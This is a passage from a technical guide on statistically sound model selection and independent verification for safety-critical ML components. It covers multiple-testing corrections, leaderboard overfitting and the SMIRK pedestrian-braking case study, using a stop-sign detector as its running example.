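Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and each one is a candidate. In ordinary training, the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this was not true of adversarial training, where the algorithm learns from pictures it has altered slightly to cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under attack fell to 43.2% about halfway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. It rose in all eight combinations of data set and attack that they report,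 by 1.2 to 31.8 percentage points.

The choice of checkpoint also changed which training method looked better. A newer method called TRADES had a reported error of 43.4% under attack, which researchers considered a substantial improvement on the older method. But its developers had used the test set to select an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues selected a checkpoint for the older method in the same way, its error was 43.2%, so most of the apparent progress came from the choice of checkpoint.

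Picking the best checkpoint on the test data also introduces selection bias. Rice and colleagues got an error of 46.9% when they picked the checkpoint on separate validation data, and 46.7% when they picked it on the test data. The bias was tiny compared with the increase in error from keeping the wrong checkpoint. These experiments concern deliberate attacks, and a detector trained on foggy pictures may not get worse in the same way. A team can find out by scoring its checkpoints on validation pictures that include fog.

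Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied selection rules for models that will work in conditions unlike those of their training data. They argue that a training algorithm for this purpose is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose among the models it produces. *SAND-mask* (2021) sets out the three rules that they compared. Suppose a team has pictures from Germany, France and Spain and wants a detector for the UK:

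- It can hold back a fifth of the pictures from each of the three countries and choose the model that does best on those.
- It can train on two countries, test on the third, repeat this for each country in turn, and choose the settings that do best on average.
- It can choose the model that does best on pictures from the UK.

The first rule favours models that do well on familiar roads, so it may choose one that relies on features British roads lack. The second favours settings that work well in an unfamiliar country, although the UK may differ from all three countries in other ways. Researchers call the third rule an "oracle" because, in the problem they study, the developer isn't supposed to have any data from the new conditions.

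Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms on seven collections of data. When they implemented it carefully, ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training data, performed as well as the best specialised methods. This suggests that uneven experimental conditions, including different selection rules, had made some of those methods look better than they were. A safety team knows where its system will operate, so it can and should use the third rule. It then needs two sets of British pictures, one to choose the model and another to measure the chosen model's performance.

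### Testing in private and publishing the best

A more recent dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of developers could test several variants of a model in private and publish only the one with the highest score. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of votes against the other model.

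The simulation shows how much this practice could raise a score, not how much it raised any real model's score. The largest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the variants differ that much in quality, most of the gain reflects a better model, but if they are equally good, all of it is luck. Scoring the published variant only on new votes would show which is the case.

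If one developer picks from 20 variants and another submits its only model, comparing their leaderboard scores is misleading even if the first developer's gain is real, because readers can't see how many variants each developer chose from. An assessor who receives results for a single stop-sign detector also can't see how many others the developer tried.

Test developers still treat Kaggle's public scores with caution. *MLE-bench* (2024), which measures how well AI agents do in past Kaggle competitions, reports that it ranks them on the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes over-fit the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots public and private scores over the course of several competitions and presents the plots as clear illustrations of over-fitting. However, some of these are the competitions with the largest average gaps between the two scores, so the plots can't show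 how common such gaps are. The survey by Roelofs and colleagues is much better evidence on that question.

### How far the findings apply to a safety test

A stop-sign team has some advantages over people who use public benchmarks. It may have six candidates or a hundred rather than tens of thousands, and it can freeze the list and test each candidate once. If it has 10,000 or more independent pictures, the benchmark studies give it good reason to believe that its best-scoring candidate is one of its best.

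A test with only a few dozen pictures of each condition is much less precise. With 59 pictures of heavy fog and a true detection rate of 95%, the standard error is 2.8 points, several times the size of the gaps that Roelofs and colleagues found in large competitions. If 100 candidates each detect only 90% of signs in heavy fog and make independent errors, there is an 18% chance that at least one detects all 59. A second small test would leave much of this uncertainty in place. *MS MARCO* (2021) compared search systems on 5,793 public queries and then on 45 private ones. The system that ranked first on the public queries ranked third or fourth on average on the private ones, depending on the measure. With so few private queries, a drop of that size is weak evidence of over-fitting.

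Small errors matter more when a model must meet a fixed threshold. In a competition, an error that raises every score by one point changes nothing, because only the order counts. A safety claim depends on the scores themselves, so the same error can let a model with a true rate of 94.5% pass a 95% threshold. Recht and colleagues found that the order of models held on new test images, but their scores fell by up to 15 points.

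Developers of a safety component also learn more from each test than Kaggle entrants do. Kaggle releases the test examples without their labels and reports only a score. A stop-sign team can look at every sign its detector missed, which makes it easier to overfit the test by accident. The team also has less incentive to avoid overfitting. A Kaggle entrant who overfits the public examples drops in the ranking when the private scores appear, but a team under pressure to release a product benefits from passing its internal test, at least until someone else tests the model.

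## Statistical tests that allow for the number of candidates

The team wants to claim that the model it chooses meets both requirements. A sample of pictures can't make this certain, so the team sets the pass marks to limit how often it could be wrong. If it repeated the whole round of testing many times with new pictures, at least one unacceptable candidate would pass in no more than 5% of the rounds. In the other rounds, every candidate that passes is acceptable, including the chosen one. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves that this protection holds however the team chooses among the models that pass, even if it compares their scores on the same pictures, although the winner's score will still be too high.

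### One model and two requirements

A p-value measures how likely a borderline model is to match or beat a candidate's result by luck. For detection, it is the probability that a model with a true rate of exactly 95% would detect at least as many signs as the candidate did. A candidate that detects 1,919 of 2,000 signs has a p-value of 0.026. The mark of 1,917 used earlier is the lowest score whose p-value is 0.05 or less.

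A team with only one model tests each requirement at the 5% level and accepts the model only if it passes both tests. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. It needs no correction for testing two requirements, because an unacceptable model has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for a requirement it violates.

Medical tests often have to meet one threshold for ill people and another for healthy people. In *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints*, Westphal, Zapf and Brannath (2019) describe the worst case, a model that is perfect on one group and exactly at the threshold on the other. A stop-sign detector that was perfect on ordinary pictures and had a true rate of exactly 95% on varied ones would pass both tests 4.2% of the time. If its true rate were exactly 95% on both groups, it would pass two independent tests only about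 0.2% of the time.

Requiring both p-values to be at most 0.05 is the same as requiring the larger one to be at most 0.05. The larger p-value therefore summarizes the evidence for the whole claim, as does the largest p-value when there are more than two requirements. However, each added test makes a good model more likely to fail at least one. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten.

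### Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections

The simplest way to allow for many candidates is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among them. With 100 candidates, each one's larger p-value has to be at most 0.0005. Each unacceptable candidate then has at most a 0.05% chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 100 times that, or 5%. This limit holds whether or not the candidates make the same mistakes.

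In the illustrative pool, this raises the pass mark on each group of pictures from 1,917 signs to 1,932, or from about 95.8% to 96.6%. A model with a true rate of 96.5% would pass one test about 95% of the time under the old mark and about 43% under the new one. Its chance of passing both tests, if they are independent, falls from 90% to 19%. The team would need about 4,600 pictures in each group to restore the 95% chance on each test.

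The team should calculate these marks from the binomial distribution. Subtracting standard errors from the score works reasonably well for a single model but is unreliable at the very small p-values that a correction requires. For 100 candidates, subtracting 3.29 standard errors would put the mark at 1,928, which a borderline model reaches about 0.16% of the time, three times as often as the correction allows.

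Sture Holm's 1979 refinement of Bonferroni's method never passes fewer candidates than the original. The team ranks the K candidates from smallest p-value to largest. It compares the first p-value with 0.05/K, the second with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first candidate that fails. The chance of passing any unacceptable candidate is still at most 5%. If m candidates are unacceptable, then when the team reaches the first of them, at least m candidates are still untested, counting that one, so the limit is at most 0.05/m. An unacceptable candidate can pass only if one of the m has a p-value that small, and the probability of this is at most m × 0.05/m = 5%.

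The six candidates from the earlier screening illustrate the correction. They also had to keep false alarms below 1%, so each has three p-values, and the table uses the largest.

| Candidate | Largest p-value | Test it comes from | Holm's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.000007 | Varied signs | 0.0083 | Passes |
| C | 0.0048 | False alarms | 0.0100 | Passes |
| D | 0.021 | False alarms | 0.0125 | Fails |
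| F | 0.026 | Varied signs | None, as testing has stopped | Fails |
| B | 0.165 | Ordinary signs | None | Fails |
| A | Above 0.99 | Varied signs | None | Fails |

Four candidates passed without the correction, and only E and C pass with it. Bonferroni's limit of 0.0083 gives the same result here, but Holm's method would still have passed C with a p-value of 0.009, which is above that limit. The correction rules out F, which had the lowest expected harm if a miss was much worse than a false alarm. The team would now choose C over E only if it judged a miss more than about 6.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

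Holm's method helps little in a large pool. If 50 of the 100 candidates have already passed, the pass mark for the next one is 1,930 instead of 1,932. The team gains much more by testing fewer models. If it uses validation data to cut the list from 100 to ten before anyone sees the internal test results, the mark falls to 1,925, and a model with a true rate of 96.5% passes one test about 75% of the time. The correction has to count every candidate tested on the internal test data, including any the team leaves out of its report.

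The team can also divide the 5% unequally, which Westphal and colleagues suggest as an extension of their method. Suppose it gives 4% to five favourites, or 0.8% each, and shares the remaining 1% among the other 95. The favourites must then get 1,924 signs right on each test, and the others 1,935, only three more than under an equal split. The chance that a favourite with a true rate of 96.5% passes one test rises to 79%. The team can use development data to choose the shares but has to fix them before the test.

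### Using the similarity between candidates

Bonferroni's correction adds up the candidates' chances of falsely passing, as if no two candidates could falsely pass together. Candidates that make the same mistakes tend to falsely pass together, so a test that measures this overlap can use a lower pass mark.

Westphal and colleagues do this with a method called maxT. For each candidate and each requirement, they calculate a standardised margin:

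margin = (score − threshold) / standard error

The test uses the smaller of each candidate's two margins, because the weaker result decides whether the candidate passes. It estimates how strongly the margins are correlated from which examples each candidate gets right and wrong. It then uses these correlations to compute a critical value c, such that the largest margin in a group of borderline candidates would stay below c 95% of the time. A candidate passes if its smaller margin exceeds c.

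The table applies this idea to the illustrative pool of 100, assuming that every candidate is weaker on varied pictures and that every pair of candidates has the same correlation. The marks use exact binomial p-values at the significance level that each critical value implies.

| Correlation between candidates' errors | Signs required out of 2,000 | Chance that a model with a true rate of 96.5% passes one test |
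|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,931 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 1,929 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 1,923 | 82% |
| 1 | 1,917 | 95% |

The gain is modest at a correlation of 0.5 and large only when candidates are nearly identical. The Šidák correction, which replaces 0.05/K with 1 − 0.95^(1/K), accounts for the saving of one sign at zero correlation. It is safe for candidates whose scores are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

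MaxT relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when the test set is small and the threshold is close to 100%. Westphal and colleagues simulated a worst case with 20 models, thresholds of 90%, and 200 people, of whom 40 were ill. The family-wise error rate was near 14%, compared with a target of 2.5%, and it reached the target only with 20,000 people. The error rate stayed below the target in their more realistic simulations, where they trained 200 models at a time and tested the promising ones on 400 or 800 people. A safety team can't assume that its candidates resemble the realistic case, so it should simulate borderline candidates with its own thresholds and sample sizes before relying on the method.

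The realistic simulations also tested the common advice to pick one model on validation data and test only that one. Even after the correction, testing several promising models increased by up to 30% the chance of finding one that demonstrably met both thresholds. Validation data often rank the best few models wrongly, and testing several gives the team a chance to fix this. The list can still be short. In one example with 200 test cases, increasing the list from 15 models to 30 raised the expected performance of the final model only from 82.49% to 82.51%.

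*Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) works through a similar choice with real data, in which 25 models predicted the risk of a disease for 71 people who had it and 119 who did not. A model had to correctly identify more than 90% of the people with the disease and more than 70% of those without it. Four models passed after correcting for multiple comparisons. Since all four were acceptable, one could choose the simplest, which used 11 terms while the others used 18 to 23.

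### Lower bounds for every candidate at once

A safety case may need a lower bound on the chosen model's performance as well as a pass. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, calculate bounds that hold for all the candidates together, so the winner's bound is valid too. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the bootstrap to make thousands of new test sets, and score every candidate on each one. All the candidates face the same new sets, so the scores preserve the similarity between them.
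2. Replace each score by its rank among that candidate's own scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes candidates with different average scores comparable.
3. Record the highest rank that any candidate achieves on each new test set. These maxima show how lucky the luckiest candidate tends to be.
4. Give more weight to the examples that the winner got wrong, which lowers its weighted score. Keep increasing the weights until a result as good as the one observed would be just rare enough, given the luck measured in step 3. The weighted score at that point is the lower bound.

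In simulations with test sets of 50 to 150 examples, these bounds reached their stated confidence more reliably than the standard methods did. Rink and Brannath also tried them on 175 breast-tissue samples. The model they selected from six similar ones scored 96.0%, with a lower bound of 92.8%. An exact binomial bound with the Šidák correction was lower, at 91.0%, because it does not account for the similarity of the models.

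The method works with any score that can give some examples more weight than others, so a team could in principle adapt it to mean average precision. It fails if the selected model makes no mistakes, as it might on 59 pictures of heavy fog, because reweighting the examples then changes nothing. Rink and Brannath suggest switching to an exact binomial bound in that case.

Each set of bounds covers only one score, which matters for a team with two requirements. If some candidates are unacceptable on ordinary pictures and others on varied ones, the chance of at least one false pass could approach 10% with 95% bounds for each score. Using 97.5% bounds for each brings it back to 5%, but in the pool of 100, with a correlation of 0.5, this roughly cancels the benefit of allowing for similarity.

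### Testing candidates in a fixed order

A team that can rank its candidates before the test may not have to divide the 5% among them. In fixed-sequence testing, the team tests the candidates in order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The first unacceptable candidate in the sequence has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, the team tests no later candidates. The probability of any false pass is therefore at most 5%, however long the sequence is.

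Angelopoulos and colleagues include this among several options in Learn then Test, a general procedure for choosing the settings of a trained model. The developer lists the possible settings, calculates a p-value for each, applies any method that controls the family-wise error rate, and can then choose any setting that passes. In one example, they adjust a detector that outlines objects in photographs, placing separate limits on three measures instead of relying on average precision. With 90% confidence, the detector has to find at least half of the objects, reach an average IoU of at least 0.5, and include the right class among its suggestions at least 75% of the time. These thresholds are far lower than those for a stop-sign detector, but the procedure would be the same.

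The order of testing matters a great deal. Suppose a team is choosing the confidence threshold at which its detector reports a sign, and the only requirement concerns false alarms. It can start with the strictest threshold, which produces the fewest false alarms, and lower it until a test fails. If the detector must also find 95% of signs, this order doesn't work because the strictest threshold misses too many signs. Testing then stops at the first threshold, even though a more moderate one might have met both requirements.

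Angelopoulos and colleagues offer two ways to reduce this risk. A team can start at several points in the sequence and divide the 5% among them, so one early failure doesn't end all the testing. It can also arrange the candidates in a network. When a candidate passes, the team moves its share of the 5% to its neighbours, which makes them easier to accept. The team has to choose the starting points or the network without looking at the test results.

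Pareto Testing uses data to choose the order in which candidates are tested. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) split the data into two parts. On the first part, they find the candidates that are Pareto-optimal across the requirements and any other goals, such as speed. They rank these by the larger of each candidate's two p-values, smallest first. On the second part, they test the candidates in that order, each at the full chosen level, such as 5%, and stop at the first failure. They then choose the passing candidate that does best on the other goals. The guarantee still holds because the second part of the data plays no role in setting the order.

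The researchers used Pareto Testing to speed up a language model by letting it skip some of its calculations. Three settings controlled what it skipped, giving 6,480 combinations, and the researchers wanted to save as much computing as possible without losing more than a stated amount of accuracy. Across five tasks, Pareto Testing found combinations that needed less computing than those found by the other methods that offered a guarantee. On the task for which the researchers report violations in detail, methods without a correction exceeded the limit on accuracy loss more often than the 10% the researchers allowed.

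Splitting the data leaves less of it for testing. If the stop-sign team uses half of each group of 2,000 pictures to rank its candidates, 1,000 are left in each group for the test, and a model must get at least 962 right (96.2%) to pass. A model with a true rate of 96.5% on both groups passes one test about 73% of the time and both tests about 54% of the time, compared with 19% for both under Bonferroni with all the pictures. But these chances apply only to the top-ranked model. If it fails, testing stops and the team has nothing to release.

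Bonferroni tests every candidate, so it can be the better method when the pool contains several good models. If ten of the 100 candidates have true rates of 96.5% on both groups and make independent errors, the chance that at least one passes both tests is about 88%. If only one candidate is that good and the first half of the data identifies it, Pareto Testing is much more likely to succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) applies Pareto Testing to the settings of a system that locates sound sources. It also warns that fixed-sequence tests depend on finding promising settings and ordering them well, which is difficult when there are many settings with no obvious structure.

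### Several rounds of testing

All these methods need a fixed list of candidates. A team that trains new models after each round doesn't have one, but it can still use a simple correction if it learns very little from the tests. This approach builds on work by Dwork and colleagues, who argue that results recorded in a few bits can lead to only a few different models.

Suppose the team tests up to ten candidates on the same test pictures, one per round, and stops as soon as one passes. If the developers learn only that a candidate failed, their feedback before any given round is known in advance. Before the fourth round, for example, it is always three failures. The test pictures can't influence the training beyond that, so the ten models are equivalent to a fixed list. Bonferroni's correction for ten candidates is therefore enough, and the pass mark is 1,925.

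If the developers also learn which requirement a candidate failed, there are three possible results after each failure: it failed on performance, on robustness or on both. The number of models that they might test over ten rounds is then

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁹ = 29,524

and the mark rises to 1,943, or about 97.2%. If they see the pictures that each candidate missed, the number of possible models is too large for any useful correction. The team should therefore use validation data to find out why a candidate failed.

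Dwork and colleagues designed the Thresholdout algorithm for analysts who need more than a pass or fail. The analyst has full access to one data set but can use the held-out data only through the algorithm. Each time she submits a model, the algorithm compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, she learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a set amount, she gets a score with random noise added. The answers are reliable even when each new model depends on earlier answers. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the scores disagree grows no faster than the square of that size.

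A stop-sign team would have to compare internal test scores with validation scores, because a detector often does so well on its training pictures that the two scores would nearly always disagree. The greater difficulty is the noise. Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, which requires that replacing any one picture hardly changes the probability of any answer. A standard way to achieve this for an average score is to add noise with a typical size of

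1 / (ε × n)

where n is the number of pictures and ε limits how much the probabilities can change. If ε is 0.1, which allows a change of about 10%, the noise for a single answer is typically 0.5 percentage points with 2,000 pictures and 17 points with 59. More answers need more noise. A team with 59 pictures of heavy fog would learn almost nothing from a score blurred that much. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that can confirm a wider range of hypotheses, which the analyst first forms on a separate exploration set.

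*The Ladder* makes a narrower promise. Its leaderboard, which shows only improvements, guarantees that the best score shown is close to the true performance of the best submission so far. It doesn't provide an accurate score for every model. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error below ε for M accounts takes a number of test examples that grows roughly as

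M / ε³

If we ignore the constants and slowly growing factors that this formula leaves out, one account needs about a million pictures for an error of at most one percentage point. With 2,000 pictures, the guaranteed error would be about eight points, so even a perfect score could not support a claim of 95% detection. The real error would probably be much smaller, since the guarantee also covers entrants who try to exploit the leaderboard, but a safety case would need other evidence to show this.

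### Matching the method to the situation

The figures for numbers of pictures in this table refer to independent pictures in each group and a 95% threshold.

| Method | Rounds | Candidates | Test data | What the team must fix in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both requirements at 5% | One | One | About 2,000 pictures, to pass a model with a true rate of 96.5% reliably | The model and the pass marks |
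| Bonferroni or Holm | One | A short list, or a large pool with several good models | About 4,600 pictures for the same reliability with 100 candidates | The list and any unequal shares of the 5% |
| maxT or simultaneous lower bounds | One | Many similar models | Enough for a simulation to confirm the error rate | The list and the confidence level |
| Fixed-sequence testing | One | Any number with a trustworthy order | As for one model | The order and the starting points |
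| Pareto Testing | One, with the data in two parts | Many models or settings with no obvious order | Enough to rank on one part and test on the other | The split, the criteria and the ranking rule |
| Pass-or-fail answers only | A few | One per round | About 2,000 pictures for ten rounds, if the models are well above 96.5% | The number of rounds and what developers may learn |
| Thresholdout or the Ladder | Many | Models that depend on earlier results | Many thousands of pictures, and up to millions for the Ladder's guarantee | The noise or the rule for showing scores, and the limit on questions or accounts |

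## Testing the chosen model on independent verification data

Tests on the internal data need a correction for the number of candidates because each candidate could do well by chance. The final test doesn't need that correction if the team first chooses one model and then tests only that model, on pictures that weren't used to choose it.

### Why the rejected candidates stop mattering

Suppose the team has chosen candidate E. The verification pictures influenced neither the training nor the choice, so E is as likely to score well on them by luck as if it were the only model the team had trained. The same would be true of any other candidate. If the chosen model violates a requirement, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that requirement at the 5% level. This limit holds whether the team rejected five candidates or 599, even if it trained them over many rounds of internal testing.

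In the illustrative pool, the pass mark for verification therefore goes back to 1,917 signs out of 2,000. A model with a true rate of 94.5% has about a 0.35% chance of reaching this mark on any one test. If one of 100 such models passed the internal test by luck and the team chose it, it would have to pass by luck again on new pictures. The chance that the pool produces a weak model that passes both rounds is about 0.1%.

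The chosen model's score is likely to fall on the verification data. If all 100 candidates have a true rate of 95%, the chosen model scores about 96.2% on the internal data but will average 95% on new pictures of the same kind. It will fail verification about 96% of the time, which is the right result for a model whose true rate only just reaches the threshold. Even a model with a true rate of 96.5% on both ordinary and varied pictures has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of the two tests.

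The verification is independent only if the team names the model, exactly as it was frozen for internal testing, before anyone opens the verification data. A developer who adjusts the confidence threshold after seeing the verification score has used the verification data to choose a new candidate.

### How independent the test should be

Hawkins and colleagues want the degree of independence to match how critical the model is. The least demanding option is separate data, for example from different hospitals. For more critical models, separate engineers or a separate organisation may also have to do the testing. A verification log records what the testers did to keep the verification data from the developers.

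Each kind of independence guards against different mistakes. A separate organisation has less reason to want the model to pass, but if it tests on pictures from the developers' own camera, it won't discover that the model depends on that camera. New pictures from a different camera could reveal this, but developers who run the test themselves may be tempted to explain away a poor result. Ideally, the stop-sign team would have outside engineers both collect the pictures and run the test. Paterson and colleagues call it crucial that verification data be collected independently of development.

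### When harder pictures lower the score

A fall in the score is difficult to interpret under AMLAS, because the verification data are meant to be hard. Paterson and colleagues expect these data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. For the stop-sign detector, they add pictures at the extremes of each condition and combinations of conditions that have troubled human drivers or earlier self-driving systems. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car using its high beam on a foggy, rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Development data that represent normal driving are unlikely to contain such a scene.

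Suppose a detector finds 98% of signs in most of the varied conditions and 80% in especially hard combinations. Its expected score is 97.1% if hard combinations make up 5% of the varied internal pictures, but 92.6% if they make up 30% of the varied verification pictures. The detector fails a 95% requirement on the second set, although its detection rates are unchanged and selection bias did not cause the drop.

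The team could correct for the mixture by scoring the two groups separately and weighting each score by that group's share of normal driving. But this only works for differences that someone has labelled. If the verification pictures also contain more dirty signs and nobody recorded the dirt, the corrected score will still be too low.

A sealed sample solves this problem more directly. When the team collects its internal test data, it can photograph twice as many signs as it needs, divide the signs at random into two halves, and give the pictures of one half to the verification team without opening them. The verification team then tests the chosen model on the sealed half and on the hard verification pictures. Suppose the model scored 97.0% on the internal half and now scores 95.8% on the sealed half and 92.6% on the hard pictures. The two halves are equally difficult on average, so the 1.2-point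 drop between them can only come from selection bias and sampling error. The further 3.2-point drop comes mostly from the harder pictures.

The estimate of selection bias is rough, because with 2,000 pictures in each half, the difference between two scores near 96% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The team doesn't need a more precise one, because the sealed score is an unbiased measurement of the chosen model. The team can apply the pass mark of 1,917 directly to that score.

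The sealed sample can't replace the hard verification data because it shares any fault in how the team collected its internal pictures, such as a missing condition or a consistent labelling error. The team should decide beforehand what the hard pictures are for. It could set a separate minimum for each dangerous combination, or use the pictures to search for failures that engineers must then explain. If the team applied the 95% threshold to whatever mixture the testers assembled, the result would depend on how many hard pictures they found.

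### What to do after a failure

If the chosen model fails, the team can train new models, reconsider the requirement or test another candidate.

To retrain effectively, developers need to know what went wrong. Paterson and colleagues suggest analysing the conditions in which the model failed, then deciding whether to change the robustness requirement and gather more data. But this analysis tells developers something about the verification data, which they aren't supposed to know. As a compromise, the verification team could name the condition, such as heavy fog with a half-hidden sign, but keep its pictures secret, and the developers could collect their own. Because even a short description comes from the verification data, the team should test the retrained model on new pictures. The old ones can be added to the development data, where hard examples are useful.

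The team can reasonably revise the requirement if the failure reveals a mistake in it, or if the manufacturer decides the car will not drive itself in heavy fog. But the team can't just delete the foggy pictures and recalculate the score, because removing the worst group after seeing the results raises any model's score, even if all the groups are equally difficult and the model was unlucky in one. The team should record why the restriction makes the car safe enough, then test the model on new pictures from the remaining conditions.

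When a test doesn't settle whether a model is safe, Hawkins and colleagues allow testers to gather more verification data. In their example, a neural network predicts a car's stopping distance safely at every tested value except three. More tests around those three points would show how far the unsafe region extends. These tests can reveal that the problem is larger than it seemed, but the failures already found still count.

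Testing the next candidate takes the least work, since the model already exists, but it is also the easiest way to misuse the verification data. Suppose ten candidates are excellent on ordinary pictures but have a true rate of exactly 95% on varied ones, and their errors are independent. Each has about a 4.2% chance of reaching 1,917. If the team tests them in turn until one passes, the chance of finding one that passes is about 35%. With 100 such candidates, it is about 99%. By then the verification data have become selection data, because the team is using them to screen its whole pool again.

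Using new pictures for each attempt prevents developers from fitting their models to the old pictures, but developers who make ten attempts still have ten chances to pass by luck.

### A budget for repeated attempts

The team can limit the risk by deciding in advance how many attempts it will allow and dividing the 5% among them, as it would for several candidates tested on internal data. The table shows the exact binomial pass marks for an equal division.

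| Attempts allowed | Signs required out of 2,000 | Chance that a model with a true rate of 96.5% passes one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,917 | 95% |
| 2 | 1,920 | 90% |
| 5 | 1,923 | 82% |
| 10 | 1,925 | 75% |

An unequal division is often better, because the team expects its first choice to pass. If it gives 4% to the first attempt and 1% to the second, the pass marks are 1,918 and 1,923. The first model then has to get only one more sign right than it would with no second attempt. A team that can't say how many attempts it will need could give 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second, and keep halving the share. The total never exceeds 5%, though later models must meet increasingly high pass marks.

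The team must set the error budget before the first attempt. If it tests its first model at the full 5% level and the model fails, no error budget is left to test a second. Fixed-sequence testing doesn't allow a second test either, because it requires the team to stop at the first failure.

The verification team must also decide whether to reuse the pictures. Suppose it has 4,000 sealed pictures for each requirement and has allowed for two attempts. It could use 2,000 for each attempt, with a pass mark of 96.0%, or all 4,000 both times, with a pass mark of about 95.7%. Using all 4,000 raises the chance of passing one test from 90% to over 99% for a model with a true rate of 96.5%. Reuse is therefore better if the second model is already on a list, or if its developers learn only that the first one failed. If the developers want to study the failures, the team should keep half of the pictures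 sealed for the second attempt.

### SMIRK, a complete case with one model

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows how much developers can learn from separate verification data. SMIRK brakes when its radar detects an object on a collision course and its camera software recognises the object as a pedestrian. Its developers divided both the human figures and the objects that should not cause braking among the three data sets. The development data contained a cylinder, the internal test data a sphere and a cone, and the verification data a cube and a pyramid. Each of the eight human figures walked or ran through 616 scripted scenarios.

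The pedestrian detector is a small YOLO model. The developers chose a confidence threshold of 0.448, at which it produced false positives in 0.1% of the validation pictures, the maximum allowed. A second model, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The requirements apply to the two models working together. Engineers from Infotiv, a separate company in the same research consortium as the developers, led the verification, so both groups had an interest in the project.

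| Measure | Limit | Internal: YOLO alone | Internal: both models | Verification: YOLO alone | Verification: both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of pictures, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of pictures, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
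| Sequences of five pictures with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% in the results | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The YOLO model exceeded the false-positive limit on both new data sets, although it had met the limit on the validation data. The developers had fitted its threshold to the validation data, which could explain part of the increase in false positives. The new sets also contained unfamiliar shapes, and the model often mistook cones for people. A sealed sample with the familiar cylinder would have helped separate the two causes. The anomaly detector rejected all the shapes and brought the false-positive rate well below the limit.

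But the anomaly detector also rejected real pedestrians. It added only 21 misses on the internal test data, but 2,762 on the verification data, most of them in one slice. A slice is a subset of the pictures with something in common, such as pedestrians who are running or close to the car. Misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600, and the only man in the verification data was the construction worker. Misses of the businesswoman rose by 13 and those of the child by 203. The detector had apparently learnt to treat the construction worker's appearance as anomalous. Internal testing couldn't have revealed this, because neither of the figures in the internal data wore work clothes.

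The overall miss rate stayed below 7%, but once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly in every later frame. The fourth row of the table also shows a discrepancy between the written requirement and the limit used in the results. The written requirement is that in 99% of sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in no more than one of five pictures, so at most 1% of sequences may exceed that rate. The results use a limit of 3%, so the verification figure of 2.3% is listed as a pass even though it fails the written requirement.

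Another slice contained pedestrians partly out of view at the edge of the picture. The two models together missed 226 of 1,031, or 22%. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* records this weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour and concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements. That conclusion is sound only if the miss limit applies to the average. One robustness requirement is that SMIRK must perform as required in every situation within its stated environment, and on a strict reading a 22% miss rate in one situation violates it.

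The developers then tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Four scenarios included the construction worker, which gives some reassurance about the rejected pictures. But 13 of the 25 used pedestrian figures from the development or internal test data, so the system test was less independent than the test of the model.

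The verification data contained 208,884 pictures but showed only three people. That is adequate for SMIRK's stated environment, which contains no people other than the simulator's figures. For a real car, three people would be far too small a sample, no matter how many pictures showed each of them.

SMIRK can't show how well verification protects a team that chooses among many models, because its developers had no rival models to choose from. The YOLO model's average precision was 0.994 on both the internal and the verification data, but there was no selection bias for verification to reveal. The developers chose only among versions saved during one training run. YOLO's standard selection rule gives 10% of the weight to average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 90% to the average over ten thresholds. The developers used only the precision at 0.5 because it was easier to explain. They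 also trained each model once, so nobody knows whether a different random seed would have produced an anomaly detector that accepted the construction worker.

### What standards and laws require

Automotive SPICE is a framework that carmakers use to assess how their suppliers develop software. Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing* reproduces the relevant part of version 4.0. That part requires developers to specify the test scenarios and how often each occurs in the test data, and to set criteria for starting and ending the tests. They must test both the trained model and the version that will run in the car, using data that "shall not be used for training".

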